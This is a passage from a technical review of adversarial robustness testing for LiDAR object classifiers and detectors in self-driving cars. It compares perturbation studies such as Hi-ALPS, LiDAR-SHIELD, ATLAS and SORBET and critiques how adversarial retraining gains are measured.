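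A search tailors its point shifts to one scan, and the next scan of the same object contains different points, so the failure may not persist. To check, the tester can crop the object from neighbouring scans and add random noise within the same limits. If the classifier also fails on many of these crops, it has a persistent problem with that object.

### Why simple perturbations expose weak models

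In their Hi-ALPS framework, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari change objects by fixed rules, without any search. They arranged the rules in levels that they expected to be increasingly hard to withstand.

| Level | Change to each object |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Random points move a short way in random directions |
| 2 | Random points move towards the object's centre |
| 3 | The outermost points move towards the centre |
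| 4 | Points appear or vanish at random places |
| 5 | Points appear or vanish in the outer part, which changes the outline |

They reserved a sixth level for adversarial searches but did not test it. The experiments used the KITTI dataset and six detectors: Part-A², PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, SECOND and VoxSeT. The results of three repetitions differed by at most 3%.

All six models withstood level 1. With half of each object's points perturbed, they kept about 75% of their clean mean average precision at level 2 and less than half at level 5. Adding points did the most damage at level 4, where the locations were random. At level 5, removing outer points usually did more damage. The researchers explain that many points inside a dense object are redundant, while the outer ones define its shape. Pedestrians, which have the fewest points, were the most vulnerable class.

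These failures are informative because the perturbations are simple. If a strong attack defeats 99% of weak models and 90% of good ones, seeing a model fail multiplies the odds that it is weak by only 1.1. If a simple perturbation defeats 60% of weak models but only 5% of good ones, a failure multiplies those odds by 12. A tester also needs strong attacks, because a model that survives one is probably good. Only 1% of weak models would survive the strong attack in this example, whereas 40% would survive the simple perturbation.

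A fixed rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. A gradient search may fail because the model is robust or because its gradients are uninformative, but a rule that moves outer points inwards uses no gradients. The Hi-ALPS comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because the framework perturbs the points inside the boxes that each detector predicts, so a detector that draws larger boxes faces larger changes.

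The levels have two other weaknesses. After level 1, the shifts get larger as well as changing direction, and separating the two effects would require the same cap on shift size at levels 1 to 3. Higher levels are also not always harder when only a quarter of the points change. In that case, performance falls through level 3, but several detectors do better at level 5 than at level 4.

The researchers consider the failures genuine because people can still recognise the perturbed objects. They support this with pictures of one scene, but did not test whether people could label the objects. With half of the outermost points removed, a pedestrian may be harder to recognise than a car.

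### Two detectors under the same white-box attack

LiDAR-SHIELD, the framework of Gkillas and colleagues, tests the opposite extreme by following gradients for 40 steps to find the most harmful shifts. The table shows what percentage of their mean average precision on clean data two detectors kept on KITTI under this attack and under two others that remove or add points.

| Detector | Shifts up to 5 cm | Up to 7 cm | Up to 10 cm | 1.5% of points removed | 300 points added, 0.5 m budget |
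|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 90.91 | 83.10 | 65.48 | 67.98 | 65.28 |
| PointPillars | 33.02 | 19.56 | 10.59 | 57.40 | 75.83 |

With shifts of up to 10 cm, PointPillars lost almost nine-tenths of its score and SECOND lost about a third. The gap was as wide on simulated driving scenes, where PointPillars kept 3.46% and SECOND kept 73.21%.

The two detectors encode points differently. PointPillars divides the ground into a grid and treats everything above each square as one vertical column, or pillar. A small network computes features for the points in a pillar and keeps the largest value of each feature, much as PointNet does for a whole object. The pillars then form a flat, top-down image that an ordinary image network can process. SECOND also divides the scene by height, giving small boxes called voxels, and processes them with three-dimensional filters that skip the empty ones.

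Gkillas and colleagues suggest that voxel-based detectors are less sensitive to shifted coordinates. One plausible reason is that the maximum over a pillar's points can depend on a single point, so moving that point changes the features of the whole pillar. But the attack may also have been weaker against SECOND, because a gradient shows how the output changes as a point moves within its voxel but not what happens when the point crosses into the next one. Their black-box attack on SECOND doesn't settle this, because it added points instead of shifting them.

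Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite in tests on nuScenes and Waymo, where voxel-based detectors were more vulnerable to shifted points than pillar-based ones. They included PointPillars but used different voxel detectors, and their attack is designed to lower a combination of the detector's class score and the accuracy of its box. They expected this attack to be particularly effective against voxels. With so few detectors of each kind and such different attacks, neither result shows that one encoding is generally safer.

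The ranking of models in LiDAR-SHIELD also depends on the type of perturbation. PointPillars did worse than SECOND when the attack moved or removed points, but better when it added them. A developer who compared the two only on moved points would pick SECOND and not learn that it is more vulnerable to added points.

Gkillas and colleagues report no results for random shifts of the same size, so it is unclear how much of PointPillars' loss at 10 cm comes from the search and how much ordinary noise would cause.

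### What an average score can hide

*ATLAS*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers nine newer detectors, including several that combine up to 32 scans. The detectors that performed best on clean data were more vulnerable to injected points but generally handled missing points better.

A tester shouldn't rely on an average, because it can hide a serious failure. A detector that combines eight scans had a mean average precision of 74.4 on clean data and 74.1 when the researchers inserted a dense phantom car at a fixed place on the road, but it accepted the phantom as real in 54% of cases. The average covers every real object in every scan, so a single false car changes it very little, even if it stands in the lane ahead and could make the vehicle brake hard.

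Filtering by confidence score would not remove all the phantoms either. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms had a confidence above 0.7.

The researchers attribute the weakness to a common training method that copies objects from one scene and pastes them into another. This improves scores on clean data but may teach a detector to accept any set of points that looks like a car, even where no car could be. As support, they report that a detector with an added memory still accepted phantoms, usually slightly more often than before. Since they did not retrain detectors without the pasted objects, the cause remains uncertain. A classifier of cropped objects is even more vulnerable, because it never sees the surrounding scene and usually has no class for "not a real object".

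*ATLAS* also shows how long a perturbation affects a detector with memory. In one removal test, a detector that combines four scans missed its target about 47% of the time when only the newest scan was attacked, even though the three earlier scans were good. When the attack stopped, the miss rate fell at once to about 15%, although the three earlier scans still lacked the target. Memory therefore gives only partial protection against an error in the current scan, but the detector recovers quickly.

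### From a wrong detection to a wrong path

A driving system uses detections to predict where other road users will go. Pham and colleagues used SORBET to study how detection errors affect these predictions. The largest effects they report look alarming, but others in the same experiments were much milder.

| Effect | Largest reported | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer obstacles detected | 23.5%, for PointRCNN after losing 60% of each obstacle's points | 9.8% for the detector TED under the same perturbation |
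| Detected position moves | 2.3 metres, for PointPillars | At most 5.3% of PointPillars' obstacles changed by more than 10 cm under 2 cm shifts |
| Predicted path moves | 9.77 metres, among the worst 1% of cases for the prediction model Trajectron++ | Less than 0.16 metres on average |

For shifts within 2 cm, the largest change in the number of detected obstacles was 17.5%, again for PointRCNN. This is more worrying than the 23.5% because ordinary sensor error can cause shifts this small.

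Pham and colleagues also say that a 2 cm shift typically grows five to eight times in the detector's output, which would be 10 to 16 cm. This cannot be typical of all obstacles, because no detector's output changed by more than 10 cm for more than about a fifth of them. It probably describes only the obstacles for which the output changed noticeably. The largest error that the researchers carried over from Apollo's detector to the path-prediction test was 5.9 metres, so 2.3 metres isn't the overall maximum.

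The three largest effects come from different models and two datasets, so they do not form one chain of events. The detection tests used KITTI, while Trajectron++ used nuScenes. Pham and colleagues measured how far detections moved in KITTI, then applied similar movements to the recorded positions of road users in nuScenes. They also tried removing a road user from a single frame and repeating the previous position in its place, which produced the 9.77-metre effect. This shows that one missed detection can occasionally mislead a path predictor badly, but not that a 2 cm shift moved a path by almost ten metres.

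To judge which deviations in the predicted path matter, the researchers compared them with the width of a lane. A car 1.73 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.935 metres on either side, so a larger sideways deviation would put it in the next lane. This threshold is more useful than a percentage because it relates the error to a change in how the car would drive. Most of the deviations were below 0.3 metres. In the worst cases with Apollo, the simulated vehicle stopped briefly for no reason but kept its planned route.

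### Tests on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) fitted a Volkswagen Passat with three LiDARs and drove it at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. On-board software perturbed the LiDAR data before the driving system received it. The researchers had first applied the same perturbations to a recording and measured how many of the original detections remained.

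| Perturbation | Detections kept in the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 94% | Collision at one severity, route completed at another |
| Impulse noise | 96% | Failure at all three severities |
| Point thinning, first method | 97% | Collision at two of three severities |
| Point thinning, second method | 74% | Route completed |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | Collision at two of three severities |

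The percentages are averages over the severities. For uniform noise, the lowest percentage at any severity was 90%. The researchers started each road test at the highest severity and reduced it only after a failure, so the second thinning method needed one successful run.

Settings that lost more detections in the recording also tended to fail more often on the road, but the link was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (1 would be a perfect match). Errors in the position of detected objects had no clear link with failure. Only two of the five settings that looked worst in the recording were among the five worst on the road. Chance may explain some of the mismatches, since the results table lists one outcome per severity.

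Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that flickering explains many of the collisions. In runs that the car completed, it detected on average at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres, yet parked cars briefly disappeared and reappeared, which gave the planning software unstable information. The average doesn't show whether missed scans are isolated or consecutive. The recording contains five scans per second, so if a system misses 6 scans out of 100, a car at 20 km/h travels about a metre during each gap if the misses are isolated, but almost seven metres if they are consecutive. A report on a sequence of scans should therefore give the longest run of consecutive errors as well as the error rate.

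The offline measure may have missed another cause, because it counts how many original detections remain but not how many false ones appear. Noise that creates phantom obstacles in the car's path could leave the score at 94% and still force a bad manoeuvre.

This car's software detected objects by geometric clustering rather than with a learned classifier. It removed the ground points, grouped the remaining points by proximity and drew a box around each group. Clustering may tolerate a sparser point cloud as long as enough neighbouring points remain, but scattered noise can join separate groups or create new ones. A neural network might respond quite differently. The results are good evidence that offline scores can mislead, but they do not show how often a wrong class label would cause a collision.

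A developer can test that more directly by replaying a recorded drive through the prediction and planning software with the correct label replaced by the wrong one the search found. Replacing the label for one scan, then for five in a row, then for as long as the object is visible shows how long the error must last before the planned speed or path changes. Truck-to-car errors may never change either, in which case they can wait. If one wrong label on a pedestrian delays braking, that failure should come first, even if it is rare in the confusion table.

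## Retraining on the generated inputs and measuring the gain

Adversarial retraining adds perturbed objects to the training data and trains the classifier again, so that it learns to keep its answer under similar shifts. Unal and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Train a base classifier on the original training objects.
2. Run the search on those objects to produce highly uncertain versions of them.
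3. Give each version the true label of the object it came from, and merge the versions with the original training data.
4. Train the classifier again on the merged data.

The search must use only training objects. If a tester retrains on failures found among the test objects, the tester can no longer use those objects to measure the improvement.

A single merge corrects weaknesses of the old network, but new ones can appear as its weights change. Standard adversarial training therefore repeats the search throughout training. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, write it as

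$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\Delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the perturbation that most increases the loss $\ell$ for the current weights $\theta$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For 10,000 objects and 50 passes through the data, a ten-step gradient search computes five million gradients. A genetic search with 500,000 model runs per object would need 250 billion runs over the same 50 passes, so it is practical only for a single merge.

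The text of the 2023 study describes a merge, but its pseudocode resembles the repeated form. The pseudocode perturbs a random object and updates two networks. The first trains on the perturbed object. The second trains on $x_{adv}$, a variable the paper never defines, and the algorithm returns this network as the robust model. If $x_{adv}$ is the same perturbed object, the robust model never trains on a clean one, which contradicts the text. Readers therefore can't tell which procedure produced the results.

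### The 2023 results

After retraining, the dense network's accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.73 and PointNet's from about 85% to about 96%. Average uncertainty fell by 0.25. Unal and colleagues report the dense network's gain as 12%, meaning percentage points. The gain is either 11 or 12 points, because they state a base accuracy of 0.62 but their listed gains correspond to a base of 0.61.

The retrained dense network had these scores for each class:

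| Class | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Bicycle | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Bus | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Emergency vehicle | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Motorcycle | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Car | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Other vehicle | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Truck | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Recall is the share of a class's objects that the network labels correctly, so the network still mislabelled 32% of pedestrians and 38% of trucks. Recall is also the safer column to use. The paper's formula for accuracy counts objects correctly kept out of a class as successes. With nine classes of similar size, the truck scores would give an accuracy of about 0.91 under that formula, not 0.64.

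It is also unclear whether the 0.73 was measured on clean or perturbed test objects. If they were clean, the result shows better ordinary accuracy but does not measure robustness. If they were perturbed, it should be compared with the base network's accuracy on the same objects, which the paper does not give.

Several other causes could explain the gain. The merged data contain more examples, and the network trains for longer. Unal and colleagues report that performance dropped when retraining began and then improved over further iterations, but they did not train a comparison network on the original data for the same length of time. Overlap between the training and test sets could also contribute. Each generated input is a slightly shifted copy of a training object, so if the test set contains a near-duplicate of that object, retraining adds more near-copies of a test object. Chance could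 also play a part, since 0.73 is the best result from 16 weight settings, each apparently run once.

The paper says that the method outperforms a state-of-the-art testing method, but its results compare only the networks before and after retraining. This comparison can't show whether any benefit came from the adversarial inputs or from more training of any kind.

### What adversarial training does to clean accuracy

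Recent experiments on point clouds usually find a small drop in accuracy on clean data. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, trained three networks on a mixture of clean ModelNet40 shapes and shapes perturbed by projected gradient descent (PGD), a common gradient search. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the scores under attack are averages over eleven attacks.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
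|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 6.0 | 76.1 |
| PointNet++ | 89.1 | 88.5 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| DGCNN | 90.1 | 88.8 | 14.6 | 77.6 |

On real indoor scans, PointNet's clean accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.3%. An 11-point rise on clean LiDAR objects would therefore be unusual. The 2023 networks may have been undertrained or short of data, but then plain copies or random noise might also have helped.

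The robust scores of Jung and colleagues also call for caution. The retrained PointNet scored 85.8% under PGD and 86.0% under another point-shifting attack, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 85.9%. A competent search against the retrained network should find at least some new failures. The attacked shapes were most likely made for the original network, although the paper describes the attacks as white-box. The scores would then show that retraining fixed the old failures, but they wouldn't measure how hard it is to find new ones.

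Protection was also weaker against attacks unlike those in training. The same PointNet scored 59.1% against an attack that deleted important points and 51.6% against one that smoothly deformed the surface. Training on three kinds of attack raised PointNet's average on ModelNet40 from 76.1% to 80.1%, but lowered its average on the indoor scans from 72.9% to 70.3%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *3D-ANC* that adversarial training could even lower average accuracy under attack. They fine-tuned a PointNet on clean shapes and shapes altered by one gradient attack. Accuracy under that attack rose from 1.6% to 15.1%, but the average over five attacks fell from 39.5% to 25.3%. Accuracy on shapes with deleted points fell from 65.0% to 36.3%. For two other networks, the average rose from 27.2% to 28.6% (DGCNN) and fell from 47.5% to 41.4% (a transformer). The attack settings differ from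 those of Jung and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable. Together, the two papers show that success against one attack is poor evidence of general robustness.

Results on driving scans are more moderate. *Efficient Model-Based Purification* (2025) tested a network that labels every point in a scan. A medium-strength attack reduced the network's score from 0.527 to 0.365, and adversarial retraining raised it to 0.431, recovering about 41% of the loss. Cleaning the scan with a small additional network before labelling raised the score to 0.460. Developers should therefore compare retraining against such a filter, which can leave the original model unchanged.

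*Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) tries to limit what the classifier loses when a perturbation removes information. During training, it deletes the points that contribute most to the classifier's answer, transforms the rest, and transfers what the model learns from each clean object to the damaged version. This discourages reliance on a few points, but if a pedestrian has only 12 points, deleting the most important ones may leave too little to justify the label.

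### Retraining for sensor error

Pham and colleagues retrained three detectors on perturbations from their SORBET framework. They kept the training set at its original size, with 33% original scans and 67% perturbed ones, so any gain could not come from having more data. The table shows the percentage change in the number of labelled obstacles that the detectors found in perturbed scans.

| Detector | Noise up to 2 cm, whole scan | Noise up to 2 cm, obstacles only | 60% of obstacle points removed |
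|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | +0.9 | +1.1 | +9.9 |
| PointRCNN | +1.2 | +1.0 | +10.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | +0.3 | +0.3 | +6.5 |

Retraining also made the number of detections more stable under perturbation. The change in that number shrank by 0.8 to 10.6% for the 2 cm noise and by 8.5 to 11.5% for missing points. The paper does not specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Percentage points are implausible for the noise, which had changed Voxel R-CNN's number of detections by only 6.4% before retraining. A relative fall of 10.6% would lower that figure only modestly, to about 5.7%.

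On the original scans, retraining for 2 cm noise changed the results by 0.1 to 0.2%, but retraining for missing points reduced detections by 4.4 to 5.1%. Pham and colleagues attribute this loss to the fixed size of the training set, which meant the detectors trained on fewer obstacles with their normal number of points.

Retraining gains about 10% on heavily thinned obstacles but loses about 5% on normal ones, so it increases total detections only if more than about a third of obstacles are heavily thinned. Keeping all the original scans and adding perturbed ones might reduce the loss, but the experiment would then need a control for the extra data.

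These results show that detectors can adapt to a known kind of random noise, but they don't show how detectors would handle shifts found through search.

### When lower uncertainty is an improvement

A fall in average uncertainty is useful only if the classifier is still less sure when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose accuracy rises from 62% to 73%, as in the 2023 study, and average uncertainty falls by 0.25. These figures alone would not show whether that condition holds.

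| | Uncertainty when right | Uncertainty when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| After, outcome A | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.36 |
| After, outcome B | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

High uncertainty predicts errors better than before in outcome A, but no longer predicts them in outcome B. Unal and colleagues report only averages, on a scale that does not fit their stated measure, so readers cannot tell which outcome occurred.

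Theory suggests that adversarial training should make a classifier less confident. Ledda and colleagues prove this for two classes under simplifying assumptions. Let $z$ be the true probability that an object is a car, and let $\beta$ now stand for how far an attack can move the car score. Ordinary training ideally gives a score of $z$, while adversarial training gives

$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1),$$

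where $\alpha$ is the new score rather than a weight in the objective. If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the score falls to 0.74 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. The classifier keeps its scores closer to the middle because a confident answer is costly when an attack succeeds.

In their experiments, which support the theory, 21 of 23 adversarially trained image classifiers were underconfident on clean images, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. If the 2023 study plotted entropy, its fall in uncertainty is the opposite of what we would expect from these results. Longer ordinary training could explain the fall, since it tends to make networks more confident in their training labels. Dropout variance might also behave differently, and neither the theory nor the experiments cover it.

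Ledda and colleagues also tested whether these classifiers resist attacks on uncertainty. For each image, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy within the noise budget. A narrow range means an attacker has little control. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes allow a maximum of 2.30 nats, the average range was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats for the 14 models with reliable results. Attacks meant to make the models overconfident succeeded on average for only 9 of the 23. These results support the claim that training against label changes also protects uncertainty, although the tables include no ordinarily trained models for comparison.

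The protection can still fail. One model kept the correct label on about 64% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. In random pairs of one image from a familiar class and one from an unfamiliar class, it assigned higher uncertainty to the unfamiliar image 84% of the time. After an attack on the unfamiliar images, that fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing. A LiDAR tester should therefore attack the classifier's uncertainty estimates separately after retraining, looking especially for wrong labels with low uncertainty.

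### Controls for a retraining trial

To find out what caused a gain, a tester should train several versions of the same network. Each retrained version should receive the same number of extra objects and the same number of training steps. The table shows invented results for such a trial, in per cent.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| Original objects only | 62 | 30 |
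| Plus plain copies | 68 | 33 |
| Plus copies with random noise | 71 | 38 |
| Plus loss-based adversarial inputs | 70 | 50 |
| Plus uncertainty-based adversarial inputs | 73 | 48 |

The uncertainty-based inputs raise clean accuracy by 11 points, but plain copies account for six of these and random noise for another three, leaving only two for the search. The benefit of searching is much clearer under attack, where both kinds of adversarial input beat random noise by at least ten points. Maximising uncertainty shows no sign of working better than maximising loss.

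For each object, the random noise must match the size of the adversarial shift. Plain copies must come from the same objects that the search perturbed, because copying more of one class, such as pedestrians, also changes the balance between classes. The two adversarial sets need the same noise budget and validity checks.

The tester should also train each version with several random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. With five runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 2.9 points, so the two-point differences in the table could be due to chance. The tester should choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the training length on a separate validation set, and use the test set only for the final comparison.

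An evaluation must report clean and perturbed accuracy separately, with recall for each class, because an average could hide a loss on ordinary pedestrians behind a gain on perturbed trucks. The perturbed tests should include types of changes absent from training, such as added and deleted points. A retrained model can also score better on clean data but develop a new weakness, such as accepting phantom objects, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to objects pasted into the training data.

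The most important control is a search for new adversarial inputs against the retrained network. The old inputs depend on where the old network's class boundaries lie, and any retraining moves those boundaries. Even a network trained on the original data with a different seed may classify many of the old inputs correctly. Testing them on such a network shows how much of the apparent improvement would have occurred without adding adversarial inputs to the training data.

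The new search needs at least the same budget and number of attempts as the old one, and its weights must be tuned again for the retrained network. It should start from clean objects, random positions within the budget and the old adversarial inputs. A gradient search alone can give misleading results. In experiments by Ledda and colleagues, one image classifier seemed the most resistant to attacks on uncertainty, but they marked its result as unreliable because its design interferes with gradients. The strongest known attack on its labels used images made for a different model.

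A tester can make the same check by running objects perturbed to fool one classifier through another, and by adding a black-box search. The tester can also test the search by raising the noise budget far above its normal limit. If the retrained classifier still appears robust when points can move by metres, the search is failing.
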